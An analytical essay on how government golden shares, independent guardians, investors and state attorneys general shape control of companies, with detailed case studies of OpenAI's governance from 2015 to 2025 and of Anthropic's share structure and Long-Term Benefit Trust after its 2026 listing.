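A golden share gives its holder, usually a government, a veto over certain decisions without ownership of the company. When British governments sold many state companies to the public in the 1980s, they kept a golden share in each of the important ones to stop a single buyer from taking it over. The share typically had a face value of £1, and its terms often prevented anyone from holding more than 15% of the company without ministers' consent. *Nippon Steel and U. S. Steel Announce Finalized Merger Agreement* (Friedman, McAllister and colleagues, 2025)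 notes that Britain still has a golden share in the defense company BAE Systems and that France has one in Thales.

These vetoes did not always last. The British government sold the carmaker Jaguar in 1984 and kept a golden share that would have protected it from takeover until the end of 1990. By 1989 Jaguar's profits had collapsed and it needed a richer partner to pay for new models. Ministers gave up the share a year early, and Ford bought the company for £1.6 billion. In 2003 the European Court of Justice ruled that the government's special share in the airport operator BAA unlawfully restricted the movement of capital.

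The US government obtained its golden share in U.S. Steel in June 2025, as a condition of letting Japan's Nippon Steel buy the company for $14.9 billion. Its leverage came from the companies' need for permission to merge, rather than for money. According to Friedman and colleagues, the share lets the government appoint one independent director. The government can also block cuts to the investment Nippon Steel promised, a move of the headquarters, moving production or jobs abroad, and some plant closures. The share pays no dividends, carries no other votes and cannot be transferred.

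The Deep Dive's *US Steel Charter Gives Trump Personal Veto Power, Not Government ‘Golden Share’* reports that US Steel's charter gives a veto to Donald Trump or his representative while he is president, and to federal agencies afterwards. In *Letter From the President to United States Steel Corporation*, Trump (2025) named a Commerce Department official to use the veto and appointed a lawyer from the same department as the government's director.

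The golden share almost certainly changed a decision at U.S. Steel within three months. In September 2025, the company said it would stop processing steel at its plant in Granite City, Illinois, in November but keep paying the roughly 800 workers. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick called the chief executive, said he would not allow the stoppage and warned that Trump would use the golden share, according to Wall Street Journal sources cited in Fortune (2025). Within days, the company announced that it would keep supplying the plant.

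*Trump Blocks US Steel Plan to Stop Processing at Plant* (Associated Press, 2025) reports that the White House confirmed it had intervened by threatening to use the golden share. U.S. Steel would not discuss that account, saying only that it had "found a solution". A local member of Congress also credited public pressure, so the threat may not have been the only cause. But the company's reversal so soon after the call is much better evidence of influence than the mere existence of a veto. It also illustrates Emerson's point that power can work without its holder using it, since Trump never had to formally refuse the plan.

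Protection for Granite City ends in 2027, while U.S. Steel's other plants are protected until 2035. Portside's *United Steelworker Talks Test Reach of Trump ‘Golden Share’ Deal* (2026) reports that the golden share also does not stop the company from moving work to non-union plants within the United States, one of the union's main fears about the takeover. Labor experts in the article thought that the job protections would help the union in its 2026 contract talks, but that the company might promise less on wages because it can no longer freely change its investment plans if business turns bad.

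Alvin Velazquez, a law professor at Indiana University, said the share would give the union significant leverage under a consistently pro-union president but was otherwise "a wild card". A government veto over an AI company would be unpredictable in the same way, because a president could use it to delay a dangerous model or to keep a profitable data center open in a contested state.

### Proposals for government stakes in AI companies

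In the summer of 2026, Senator Bernie Sanders introduced the American A.I. Sovereign Wealth Fund Act. According to *Scaling Sovereign Wealth* (Wu, 2026), the bill would claim 50% of every "systemically important" company in the AI industry, from developers to chipmakers, and use the proceeds to pay every American annually. A few weeks later, the Financial Times reported that Altman had met Trump administration officials and made his own proposal.

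Wu asks which forms of ownership distribute the gains from AI and which strengthen public oversight. Annual payments require only cash-flow rights, so shares without votes would be enough. Stopping a dangerous release requires only control rights, which the government could hold through a single share that pays nothing, as it does at U.S. Steel. If the government's half of a company carried ordinary votes, the government could defeat any resolution that needed a majority but could not pass one alone. Shareholders vote on matters such as electing directors and approving mergers, but rarely on whether to release a product.

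Owning ordinary shares could even make a government a worse guardian. Tern, the invented AI laboratory, would lose $12 billion by delaying a release for six months. A government that owned half of Tern would bear $6 billion of that loss and have less to pay citizens who had come to expect an annual check. A government with only a golden share would lose nothing directly, although it might still care about jobs or competition with China.

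In 2024, McDonnell and Rozenshtein made the more modest suggestion that government might appoint one or a few directors, or send observers, to gain information and some voice without taking control. They compared this to a proposal to give banking regulators a golden share in the most important banks. They also suggested that companies with stronger governance could get lighter regulation or an advantage in winning government contracts. This second idea deals directly with the problem of money, because keeping its guardians would bring a company revenue that it could lose by removing them.

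### Too little or too much

Fried and Reiter argue that guardians may do too little or too much because nothing rewards them for pursuing the mission and they do not answer to investors. Founders, investors and employees with shares can therefore press them to put profit first, but guardians are also free to go so far that they harm investors and bring about the opposite of what they wanted.

The conflict at Ben & Jerry's stems from Unilever's purchase of the company in 2000. Unilever agreed to install independent directors who would choose their own successors and could override Unilever to protect the brand's integrity and social mission. For about two decades, the two sides settled their disagreements in private. After the directors' announcement about the Israeli licence in July 2021, opponents organized boycotts, several US states sold their Unilever investments, an activist investor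 intervened, the directors and Unilever fought several lawsuits, and Unilever's chief executive resigned.

The directors had said that selling ice cream in Israel was inconsistent with their mission, but Unilever responded in 2022 by making those sales permanent. Unilever spun off its ice cream businesses in 2025, so the directors can no longer impose costs on Unilever.

Fried and Reiter say that Unilever lost far more market value than Ben & Jerry's had ever been worth. The dispute may not account for all of that loss, because Unilever's shares also fell in January 2022 on news of its failed £50 billion bid for GlaxoSmithKline's consumer health business. The two decades of private settlements also pose a problem for their argument, since the directors may have won useful concessions at little cost that outsiders cannot count. Fried and Reiter identify only three companies with guardians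 who can override investors, and they say that guardians backfired at two of them, Ben & Jerry's and OpenAI. These cases show that guardians doing too much is a real danger, but there are too few of them to estimate how often it happens.

Ben & Jerry's also fits poorly with the argument about money, because Fried and Reiter's account mentions no shortage of cash. The guardians defied Unilever, an owner with vastly more money than they had, and Unilever took about a year to get around them. It found another way to give the licensee what it needed, so it did not have to persuade the directors or threaten their funding. A guardian can therefore lose to an owner even at a company that does not need new investors.

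Fried and Reiter's preferred remedy is to let a large majority of investors dismiss the guardians, as Anthropic's charter does. That would discourage guardians from doing too much, but it would give them another reason to do too little.

### Why Weiss expects little from these structures

Weiss worries more about weak guardians than reckless ones. His term "aligned structuring" covers any arrangement of control, profits and legal form that is meant to put the public interest first. He argues that policymakers should encourage such arrangements only if the arrangements change decisions and do not drive away so much capital and talent that society loses more than it gains. He thinks the best-known versions have difficulty meeting either condition.

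Apart from the influence of funders, his main doubt about guardians is whether they are competent. A guardian with no financial interest may still know much less about the product than the founders do. Larkspur's doctors might delay a translation tool over an awkward phrase that every nurse would understand, then approve another that occasionally drops the word "not". This also complicates Fried and Reiter's remedy. If guardians do too much because they misunderstand the technology, investors who dismiss them may get replacements who understand it no better.

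Weiss also doubts that capping investors' profits makes them more patient, which was partly the aim of OpenAI's old structure. A cap matters little to a technology company that invests for strategic reasons, or to an investor who profits from a side contract. It may even make other investors less willing to wait. Suppose an investor's share of Larkspur will be worth $100 million if the company releases its product today. If the company spends a year on safety work instead, the share is equally likely to be worth $300 million or $60 million.

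| Investor's return | Release today | Wait a year (average) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| No cap | $100 million | (300 + 60) ÷ 2 = $180 million |
| Capped at $100 million | $100 million | (100 + 60) ÷ 2 = $80 million |

Without a cap, the investor does better on average by waiting. With a $100 million cap, the investor prefers to release immediately, because waiting brings a risk of loss and no chance of gain. The example depends on safety work raising the product's possible value. If the work only cost money, the investor would want to release immediately with or without a cap.

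Weiss thinks the public-benefit form adds little. Directors of ordinary companies can already spend money on safety if they can plausibly argue that it will increase the company's long-run value, and courts rarely second-guess them. Shareholders can agree in advance not to sue, and start-up investors seldom sue anyway because it would hurt their reputations. xAI's experience fits this view, since it adopted the form easily and dropped it just as easily. *Drakes Landing* is an exception, because it frees directors of public-benefit corporations from the duty to seek the best price when the law gives ordinary directors the least freedom. That freedom could be valuable to an AI company that might one day need a rescue or a buyer.

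### When a veto needs money behind it

The argument about investor dependence includes the claim that a veto cannot fund its alternative. Whether this matters depends on what the guardian wants to stop and how much the company had counted on the money. A rough way to check is to work out the company's headroom:

headroom = cash in hand − net spending until more money is certain to arrive

A company can obey a veto without asking anyone for help if doing so costs less than its headroom, which is the cash it will have left when new money arrives. Tern has $60 billion and burns about $3.3 billion a month. If it is certain to receive new money in 14 months, it will burn about $47 billion before then. That leaves headroom of $13 billion, enough for a six-month delay that costs $12 billion. If the money is 16 months away, the headroom is less than $7 billion. Tern would then be more than $5 billion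 short for the six-month delay, but it could still afford a three-month delay at half the cost.

Some vetoes cost almost nothing. If a foreign government unexpectedly offered to buy a copy of Tern's best model, refusing would not hurt Tern's budget, which never included the sale. Stopping one release also costs much less than stopping a whole line of research. But these costs add up, and a guardian who delays three models in a row may find that Tern cannot afford the third delay, even though each was reasonable.

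U.S. Steel could afford to comply at Granite City because it had already planned to keep paying the workers and its new owner had promised $11 billion of investment. Jaguar lacked money, and although ministers could have used their golden share to keep Ford out for another year, that would not have funded any new cars. The directors of Ben & Jerry's could refuse to renew a licence, but the owner could still reach the result they opposed another way, so their problem was limited authority rather than a lack of money.

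When money is tight, a power to appoint directors can achieve more than a veto, because the board controls the budget. Guardians who choose most of the board can appoint directors who will hire fewer people and rent less computing so that the cash lasts longer. That would mean giving up growth, which a leading AI company may be unwilling to do, since if it fell behind its rivals it could lose the influence that the guardians hoped to use.

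A power to block a deal can sometimes also bring in money, if the other side wants the deal badly enough. Friedman and colleagues could not tell whether Nippon Steel had offered its $11 billion or the US government had demanded it. If the government demanded it, its power to refuse the merger helped fund the result it wanted. MPower's lenders might have accepted less control if an independent guardian had been able to veto the deal, because a collapse would have put their $109 million of loans at risk. But MPower had only weeks before its cash deadline, and a guardian could have found out whether the lenders would back down only by risking a default.

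## How investors' conditions and state officials shaped OpenAI, 2015 to 2025

The nonprofit board that governed OpenAI in 2023 had more legal power than the holder of any golden share. It could dismiss the chief executive and choose its own successors, and no investor had a vote. But OpenAI needed billions of dollars that only outsiders could supply. Its history is therefore a test of whether funders who can withhold money set conditions, whether those conditions favor financial returns, and whether a board yields to funders even when it has the legal power to refuse.

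Much of the evidence comes from *Musk v. Altman*, a lawsuit in which Elon Musk, one of OpenAI's founders, accused its leaders of abandoning its charitable purpose and Microsoft of helping them. Most of the main figures testified under oath at the trial in Oakland in spring 2026, which also made their private messages public. The jury sided with OpenAI in May, and Musk said he would appeal, according to KTVU's *Live updates* (2026). Some witnesses had large financial interests in the company. WIRED's *Ilya Sutskever Stands by His Role in Sam Altman’s OpenAI Ouster* reports that Sutskever, the former chief scientist, held about $7 billion of OpenAI's shares and Greg Brockman, its president, about $30 billion.

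### From donations to capped profits

Donations to OpenAI fell far short of what its founders had hoped. Sutskever testified that they realized in August 2017 how much more they needed, after OpenAI's software beat an elite human player at a video game competition. The local news site Piedmont Exedra reports that they would need a computer comparable to the human brain to make further progress. "If there is no funding, there is no big computer," Sutskever told the court, according to Courthouse News' *Microsoft CEO calls OpenAI ‘amateur city’ in Musk-Altman feud*.

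The founders discussed creating a business that could take investment. Musk, who had donated $38 million, wanted to control it, but the others refused, according to OPB's *OpenAI's Sam Altman takes the stand* (2026). They refused even though OpenAI was short of money. Musk, the first funder to ask for control of the organization, left the board in February 2018.

Rosie Campbell, who worked on safety at OpenAI, accepted that commercial AI products needed a large amount of computing but testified that this was "not necessarily needed to achieve the mission", Piedmont Exedra reports. If she is right, OpenAI came to depend on investors because it chose to build the most powerful models itself. A nonprofit that only studied the risks of other companies' models could have relied on donations.

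In 2019 the nonprofit created a subsidiary that could take investors' money and pay each investor a return capped at a multiple of what they had put in. OpenAI set the cap at 100 times for the first investors, so someone who invested $10 million could receive at most $1 billion. Any profit beyond the caps would go to the nonprofit, whose board also controlled the subsidiary.

Microsoft became by far OpenAI's largest investor. It had been selling OpenAI computing at a discount, but its chief executive, Satya Nadella, testified that Microsoft could not afford to keep doing so as the bills grew. OpenAI's subsidiary could pay investors a return, which gave Microsoft a reason to spend more. Microsoft invested $1 billion in 2019, $2 billion in 2021 and $10 billion in 2023, according to Quartz (2026).

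The cap on Microsoft's return was far below 100 times its investment, but it rose over time. Luciano-Adams (2026), in *Microsoft CEO Testifies in Oakland Trial, Defends Partnership with OpenAI*, reports that the 2023 terms entitled Microsoft to $92 billion on its $13 billion investment, or about seven times as much. From 2025 the cap would grow by 20% a year, on top of inflation, until OpenAI had paid it. After four increases it would reach $191 billion before inflation. A cap that grows this fast limits an investor's return only if the company makes very large payouts early. Microsoft had used OpenAI's need for money to weaken the cap that was supposed to limit investors' returns.

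Besides a return, Microsoft also wanted access to OpenAI's technology and influence over its decisions. By 2023 it had an exclusive license to sell products built on that technology, the right to place 20 of its employees inside OpenAI, and a say in major decisions that affected sales. In a 2022 email, Nadella wrote that it made no sense to spend so much without "control of destiny". GeekWire describes another email in which he worried that Microsoft would become the next IBM and OpenAI the next Microsoft. WIRED reports that in early 2023 he told Altman "sooner is best" about charging for ChatGPT. These conditions support the premise that funders press for commercial advantage, although much of the advantage Microsoft wanted was access to the technology.

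Microsoft's haste also conflicted with safety procedures at least once. According to *The Fall and Rise of Sam Altman*, Microsoft tested GPT-4 in India without approval from the two companies' joint safety committee, and Altman did not tell OpenAI's board. But Microsoft had come to depend on OpenAI too. Nadella testified that Microsoft was "taking a massive dependency on OpenAI", because it had diverted scarce computing from its own AI teams.

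### Six days in November 2023

In November 2023 OpenAI's board had six members. Altman, Brockman and Sutskever worked at the company. The other three were Adam D'Angelo, who ran the question-and-answer site Quora; Helen Toner, a researcher on AI policy; and Tasha McCauley, a technology entrepreneur. Any four members could dismiss the chief executive. McCauley testified that when she joined in 2018, she believed OpenAI was "structured to resist pressure from investors".

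Microsoft had no seat on the board, but OpenAI trained and ran its models in Microsoft's data centers. According to press reports that month, Microsoft had so far handed over only a fraction of its latest $10 billion investment, much of which was to come as computing, so it still had funding and computing to withhold. OpenAI's employees were also about to sell some of their shares to outside investors, led by the venture firm Thrive Capital, at a price that valued the company at $86 billion.

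On Thursday, November 16, Toner, McCauley, D'Angelo and Sutskever signed a document dismissing Altman and making Mira Murati, the chief technology officer, interim chief executive, according to *Mira Murati’s deposition pulled back the curtain on Sam Altman’s ouster* (Field, 2026). Lopatto (2026) reports from the trial that they had not consulted Microsoft, other investors or customers.

On Friday the directors announced Altman's dismissal on OpenAI's website, saying that he had not been "consistently candid" with them. They also removed Brockman from the board, and he quit the company that day. Nadella had received no warning. He testified that a director should have called him first, since Microsoft was OpenAI's largest investor.

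By Saturday Microsoft's lawyers had drawn up papers for a new company that could employ Altman, Brockman and anyone who followed them. Meanwhile, OpenAI's directors considered merging it with Anthropic and making Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, the head of OpenAI, but neither happened. Toner testified that the idea was "worth considering" among a set of difficult options.

Altman and the directors negotiated through the weekend. Altman texted Murati that D'Angelo was seeking a compromise, but that he and Nadella had told D'Angelo it would not work. On Sunday night the board replaced Murati with Emmett Shear, a former head of the video site Twitch, and said it stood by its decision. Murati told Altman that the directors "don't care if everyone quits" and that she hoped Nadella could help undo it.

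On Monday Nadella announced that Altman and Brockman would join Microsoft and offered jobs to the rest of OpenAI's staff. More than 750 employees, nearly the whole company, signed a letter threatening to accept the offer unless the board resigned. Murati signed first. Hetzner and Ivanova (2023) reported that day in *Ilya Sutskever, the OpenAI cofounder who helped oust CEO Sam Altman* that Sutskever had also signed and had written publicly that he "deeply regrets" his part in the dismissal.

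Microsoft offered up to $29 billion for the staff, according to Atkins (2026) in *Microsoft CEO Defends Role In OpenAI's Rehiring Of Altman*. The American Bazaar reports that Microsoft itself estimated the cost at nearly $25 billion. Either figure is around twice what Microsoft had invested in OpenAI.

On Tuesday Altman exchanged texts with Microsoft's executives about who would sit on a new board, and late that night OpenAI announced that he would return. Of the four directors who had dismissed him, only D'Angelo stayed on the board.

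### Why the board reversed itself

Investors took Altman's side. Fortune (2023) reported within days that investors led by Microsoft had pushed for his return and for a new board. Nadella denied at trial that he had demanded it. In the messages Field and GeekWire describe, Microsoft's executives support Altman and judge candidates for the board, but nobody threatens to cut off money or computing.

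Toner testified that Microsoft's offer of jobs "changed the calculus" and "significantly increased the credibility of employees' threats" to leave. Microsoft could have made that offer without being an investor. The staff also had other places to go. Nadella said he made the offer partly because he feared they would start their own company or be recruited by others. Microsoft's earlier investment mattered mainly because it came with a license to OpenAI's technology, which would have let staff who moved to Microsoft continue much of the same work.

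The employees had more direct leverage. If nearly all of them had left, the directors would have kept full legal control of a company that could no longer build anything. That would have been true even if OpenAI had held five years of cash, so the episode is weak evidence that guardians lose when a company needs investors' money. Money did influence the employees, because the dismissal put their share sale in doubt and Altman's return made it likely again. But many also admired Altman or feared for their projects, and the letter does not show why each person signed it.

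The directors made their position much worse by failing to explain the dismissal. They had a 52-page memo from Sutskever that accused Altman of "a consistent pattern of lying", and Murati had supplied much of the material for it. Yet they told employees almost nothing and had not let Altman or Brockman answer the accusations before the vote. Nadella said he never got a clear reason. Murati did not tell her team that her complaints had helped to persuade the board. Toner testified that Murati had been "waiting to see which way the wind would blow" and had not realized that her support could decide the matter. Sutskever thought his fellow directors were inexperienced, had rushed and had taken poor legal advice.

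Of the three explanations, the board's silence probably matters most, because it gave employees who might have doubted Altman no reason to stay. The threat to leave was serious because nearly all employees joined it, and Microsoft had offered to hire them, so they could believably carry it out. A fuller explanation from the board might still have failed, since employees with millions of dollars in unsold shares had a financial reason to reject it. Sutskever said he changed sides because he feared the turmoil would destroy OpenAI, and he called his reversal "a Hail Mary" to save the company.

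The directors fired Altman without consulting any funder, which also fits poorly with the idea that boards work out what funders will accept and act accordingly. According to California Insider, Altman later said that the board had been legally able to fire him but that "in practice it didn't quite work", which he called a governance failure.

The new board commissioned the law firm WilmerHale to investigate Altman's dismissal. OpenAI published a summary in March 2024 but never the full review. WilmerHale concluded that the dismissal resulted from a breakdown of trust between the directors and Altman, rather than concerns about product safety, the pace of development or OpenAI's finances, so investors did not simply overrule a safety decision. The firm also found that the directors had acted within their authority, but that Altman's conduct had not required them to remove him. In his memo,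 however, Sutskever complained that Altman had created a bad environment for developing safe AI, so distrust and safety concerns were less separate than the summary implied.

### Microsoft and the new directors

Microsoft's influence on the choice of new directors is easier to document than its influence on Altman's return. WIRED reports that Nadella and his colleagues discussed 14 possible directors and objected to at least two. One of the 14 later joined the board. GeekWire, citing the text messages, reports that Kevin Scott, Microsoft's chief technology officer, gave a "strong, strong no" to Diane Greene, who had run Google's cloud business. Nadella objected to her and to a former Amazon director because both had ties to Microsoft's competitors.

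None of the people Nadella suggested as directors had a background in AI safety. "I didn't think the challenge was safety," he testified. He wanted directors mature enough to keep OpenAI from collapsing. Campbell said she had worried at the time because the new directors lacked their predecessors' experience with safety.

Altman proposed a board of D'Angelo, the software executive Bret Taylor and Larry Summers, a former US Treasury secretary. Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, thought Summers "too risky", but Summers joined anyway. Nadella pointed out that Altman had asked for his opinion and that the board could have ignored it. The departing directors formally chose their successors, but the company's main funder helped to decide who would protect OpenAI's mission, and it did so on commercial grounds. Microsoft's influence on that choice may have had a more lasting effect than Altman's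 return, because the new board would decide whether to give up the nonprofit's control.

### Funding with a deadline

In October 2024 OpenAI raised $6.6 billion from investors who valued it at $157 billion. They wanted OpenAI to become an ordinary for-profit company, without caps on their returns, within two years. If it missed that deadline, they could ask for their money back or, by some accounts, turn it into debt.

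The next round had a shorter deadline and a much larger penalty. In March 2025 the Japanese investment group SoftBank agreed to lead an investment of up to $40 billion, at a valuation of $300 billion. SoftBank would supply $30 billion itself and find other investors for the rest. The first $10 billion was due that spring and the other $30 billion by the end of the year. But if OpenAI did not restructure by December 31, 2025, the total could fall to $20 billion. The potential $20 billion reduction was about three times what OpenAI had raised in the previous round.

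These terms are the clearest evidence in OpenAI's history that funders who can withhold money set conditions, and that those conditions concern financial returns. OpenAI had many possible investors, which would normally reduce each one's influence, but they wanted the same change, so replacing one with another would not have helped OpenAI much.

The terms are weaker evidence that investors overcame resistance, because OpenAI's executives also wanted the change. OpenAI had been planning to restructure before the October round closed, and Taylor testified that the new structure would attract a broader range of investment. The deadline and its penalty gave the executives a useful argument to put to anyone who hesitated.

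In December 2024, OpenAI proposed turning its business into a public benefit corporation. The nonprofit would have received shares in the business but lost control of it. Robert Weissman, of the consumer group Public Citizen, valued that control at $30 billion or more, according to The Markup (2025), and said that the nonprofit's board was not exercising any real authority. The nonprofit's directors were the people best placed to resist the plan, but they were willing to give up control. Most of them also oversaw the business that needed investors' money, so it is hard to tell whether they gave way to investors or agreed with them.

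### The attorneys general

State officials could stand in the way, which the nonprofit's directors had chosen not to do. OpenAI's nonprofit is a Delaware corporation headquartered in California, and the attorney general of each state supervises charities and can go to court to protect their assets. Delaware's attorney general represents a charity's beneficiaries, who under OpenAI's mission are all of humanity.

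Kathy Jennings, Delaware's attorney general, opened a review on October 9, 2024, about a week after the $6.6 billion round closed. She hired the investment bank Moelis to examine the finances and worked with California's attorney general, Rob Bonta. In April 2025 a group of nonprofits, labor leaders and foundations asked Bonta to protect OpenAI's charitable assets. OpenAI's *Response to Petition for Attorney General Action* (2025) dismissed the request as based on "serious misconceptions".

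By then OpenAI had already changed its plan, announcing in early May that the nonprofit would keep control of the business. The Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025) attributes the change to "engagement and prompting" by Jennings and Bonta. Officials have an interest in claiming credit, but OpenAI also said at the time that it had decided after discussions with both offices and with civic leaders.

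SoftBank's deadline probably gave the attorneys general more bargaining power, because a lawsuit that lasted into January 2026 could have cost OpenAI $20 billion even if they lost. No published account of the negotiations confirms that they used this advantage. Investors' deadlines usually put pressure on a company's guardians, but this one gave OpenAI a strong reason to settle with outsiders who wanted the guardians to keep their powers.

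The two officials announced in late October 2025 that they would not object to the revised plan. OpenAI completed the restructuring, and SoftBank paid the rest of its investment by the end of December.

### The OpenAI Foundation's powers

The nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, received 26% of the new public benefit corporation. Microsoft received 27%, and employees and other investors held the remaining 47%. The foundation also received a warrant that entitles it to more shares if OpenAI's share price rises more than tenfold after 15 years. The restructuring removed the caps on investors' returns.

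The foundation controls the company through a special class of shares, Class N, rather than through its 26% stake. These shares give the foundation's board the sole power to appoint the company's directors and the power to remove them. The California Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025) also lists acts that need the foundation's written approval, including changing the company's mission, selling the company or its material assets, and, with an exception for some acquisitions, creating other shares that vote on directors. Only the foundation's board can decide to give up the Class N shares.

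On safety and security, the company's directors must consider only the mission, not shareholders' financial interests. This is much stricter than a public benefit corporation's ordinary duty. The agreement also lets the attorney general sue in a California court without owning shares, a power that Delaware's public-benefit law does not provide.

The foundation's Safety and Security Committee reviews how OpenAI develops and releases its models. It can require changes and can halt a release, even when the model meets OpenAI's own risk thresholds. Its chair, the computer scientist Zico Kolter, sits on the foundation's board but not on the company's. He may attend all the company's board meetings and receives the same information as its directors. The company must also give the foundation reasonable access to its research, models and staff without charge, and the foundation's board settles disputes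 over what is reasonable. The committee can therefore ask OpenAI's own engineers about the product, which partly addresses Weiss's worry that guardians know too little about it.

The attorneys general kept some oversight. The foundation must give California at least 21 days' notice before it agrees to a change of control, a change of mission or the loss of its power to appoint directors. The notice gives the attorney general time to go to court, but not the power to forbid the change. Senior people from the company must be available to meet the attorney general's office every quarter, and members of a foundation committee must be available twice a year.

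The main weakness is that the foundation's board oversees a company board made up largely of the same people, so directors who objected to the company's decisions would mostly have to overrule themselves. At the time of the trial, every foundation director except Kolter also sat on the company's board, according to Courthouse News. The agreement gave OpenAI until October 2026 to have a second director who served only on the foundation's board.

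The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025) reports that Weissman called the foundation's control "illusory" and said nothing showed that the nonprofit had ever made the business follow its values. The board's dismissal of Altman is an obvious exception, although it lasted less than a week. The directors who replaced that board may have learned from it to avoid such a confrontation.

The committee's power is also narrower than its wording suggests. It can stop a release, but the company's board still decides how much to spend on safety research and how much computing to buy. As part of the restructuring, OpenAI agreed to buy another $250 billion of computing from Microsoft, and Microsoft gave up its position as OpenAI's exclusive cloud supplier, according to Fortune (2025). A halt would reduce OpenAI's income but not what it owes under that commitment, and nothing in the two states' agreements compensates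 for the loss.

### What the nonprofit gave up

David Schizer, a former dean of Columbia Law School who testified for Musk as a paid expert, argued that the nonprofit gave up value in 2023 and 2025 without properly checking what it got in return. Under the 2023 terms, OpenAI would have had to pay out $275 billion to satisfy all the caps, of which only $6 billion, or 2.2%, would have gone to the nonprofit. But the nonprofit would then have received everything above the caps.

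Whether 26% is a better deal depends on how soon OpenAI pays out its profits. Suppose it distributed $852 billion, its valuation at the time of the trial, all at once. The table assumes that every investor's cap grew by 20% a year from 2025 and leaves out inflation.

| Time of payout | Investors' share under the caps ($ billion) | Nonprofit's share under the caps ($ billion) | Nonprofit's share at 26% ($ billion) |
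| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Before any increase | 269 | 583 | 222 |
| After four increases | 558 | 294 | 222 |
| After six increases | 803 | 49 | 222 |

On these assumptions, the old terms would have been worth more to the nonprofit until about 2029, when a fifth increase would have pushed its share below $222 billion. Few people expected OpenAI to pay out nearly this much so soon, and investors might have valued it at less than $852 billion if their returns had stayed capped. The nonprofit may therefore have made a reasonable trade in 2025, but largely because it had accepted unfavorable caps in 2023.

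### What the funders obtained

The plan that OpenAI announced in December 2024 and the result of October 2025 differ in one important respect.

| | Capped-profit company | December 2024 plan | October 2025 result |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Investors' returns | Capped | Uncapped | Uncapped |
| Nonprofit's financial claim | Its own capped return and everything above the caps | Shares, in an amount to be settled | 26% and a warrant |
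| Control of the business | Nonprofit | The company, without nonprofit oversight | Nonprofit |

Investors got the uncapped shares they had asked for, and SoftBank paid in full even though the nonprofit had kept control. Either investors had never needed the nonprofit to give up control, or they wanted uncapped shares badly enough to drop the demand. Either way, OpenAI's first plan had offered them more than they required. The argument predicts such an offer from a board that tries to anticipate its funders' demands, but executives who wanted to be free of the nonprofit would have drafted the same plan. The funders forced OpenAI to change its structure by a fixed date, but the nonprofit kept control in the new structure only because two public officials, who had no money in the company, intervened.

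## Investors without votes: the leverage that remains over Anthropic

OpenAI's nonprofit needed two public officials to keep it in control, whereas Anthropic relies on its share structure. By the time Anthropic went public in November 2026, its founders and its trust could together elect every director, and no investor could outvote them. Any influence funders have must therefore come from something other than votes, which makes Anthropic a stricter test of the argument than OpenAI was.

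### Who chooses the directors

Anthropic's *Form S-1* (2026) describes five classes of share. *Anthropic After the IPO* (Zinner, 2026), which draws on the final prospectus, explains that the Long-Term Benefit Trust elects four of the board's seven directors and the general shareholder vote elects the other three. The founders' single Class F share carries 50.1% of that general vote, so they can fill all three seats without anyone else's support.

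| Class | Main holders | Votes | Claim on profits |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A | The public and the founders | One per share, together 49.9% of the general vote | Yes |
| N | Amazon, Google and other business partners | None, except where the law requires them | Yes |
| F | The seven founders, through their own company | 50.1% of the general vote | No |
| T | The trust | Elects four of the seven directors | No |
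| E | Employees other than the founders | Certain limited matters only | No |

The founders vote their share as a group, and any four of the seven can decide how to cast it (Wise, 2026, *Anthropic IPO Live*). If most of them cannot agree, its votes follow the split among Class A holders, according to *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk* (Lichtenberg, 2026). For example, if one founder had left and the other six split three to three, the Class A holders would decide the matter. They would also permanently gain the founders' share of the general vote if the holding company had fewer than three founders for 90 days, because the Class F share would disappear. Even then, the trust would choose four directors.

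Zinner reports that Amazon owned 14.6% of Anthropic after the sale and Google 13.4%, before a small dilution from extra shares that the sale's banks had an option to buy. Together they hold more than a quarter of the company but have no say in general votes. Shares that either company sells to an unaffiliated buyer generally become Class A shares, which carry votes, but Class A as a whole cannot exceed 49.9%.

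Investors had more power before the sale. *Anthropic's corporate structure*, by the blogger loops (2026), reports that Anthropic created a board seat for its investors to fill in 2023, and that Yasmin Razavi still held it in October 2026. Under the new arrangement, the trust fills four seats and the founders can fill the rest, which leaves none for investors. The Information's *Anthropic Seeks Palantir-Style Voting Control for Seven Co-Founders Ahead of IPO* reports that Anthropic asked its shareholders to approve the founders' voting control, so the founders did not impose the arrangement on them.

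The trust's majority is less solid than its four of the seven board seats would suggest. In early October one of those four seats was vacant, so the trust had chosen only three of the six sitting directors, and the chief executive, Dario Amodei, could break a tie. The trust could secure a majority by filling the seat, although Zinner notes that one of its four choices needs additional approval.

Bilanz's *Wer bei Anthropic vor dem Börsengang wirklich mitbestimmt* (2026) says the trust can stop company decisions, but Popular AI's *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude* (2026) reports that, according to the S-1, the trustees have no authority over daily management or strategy. Both can be right if the trust works through directors it can replace. Anthropic must also warn the trust before certain acts, such as handing over a sufficiently capable model, which gives those directors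 time to object.

### Whether investors can still end the trust

Anthropic called the trust an experiment when it introduced it in 2023. According to Anthropic's *The Long-Term Benefit Trust*, a large enough supermajority of shareholders could change the trust and its powers without the trustees' consent, and the required majority would rise as the trust came to choose more directors. *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, 2023) calls this power "a kind of failsafe". By late 2025, one route to such a change required 85% of the voting power, while another depended on 75% of the founders' voting stock, according to Longterm Wiki (2026).

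Fried and Reiter were thinking of this clause when they presented Anthropic as a better model than OpenAI. Fortune (2026) reported in June that a supermajority of Anthropic's investors could still terminate the trust.

Those accounts predate the charter that Anthropic adopted for its share sale. Loops examined an intermediate version from September and found nothing that let shareholders override the trust. The charter let the trust's special share become an ordinary one only if the trust agreed. Loops presumed that any power to dissolve the trust lay in the trust agreement, which Anthropic had not published. Anthropic filed the trust and founder agreements with its S-1 later that month, according to *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes* (Rijo, 2026).

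Mowshowitz, who read the S-1 in detail, concludes that the founders can overrule the trust if the employees join them. He does not list investors among those who can, and the distribution of votes supports him. If ending the trust takes a majority or supermajority of the general vote, outside investors cannot reach it, because all Class A shares together carry only 49.9% of that vote and the founders own some of them. Amazon and Google would add no votes to the investors' total.

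If the old 85% threshold still applied to the general vote, the founders would need another 34.9 points on top of their 50.1%, or about 70% of the Class A votes. Outside investors could stop the founders from ending the trust if enough of them objected, but they could not end it themselves.

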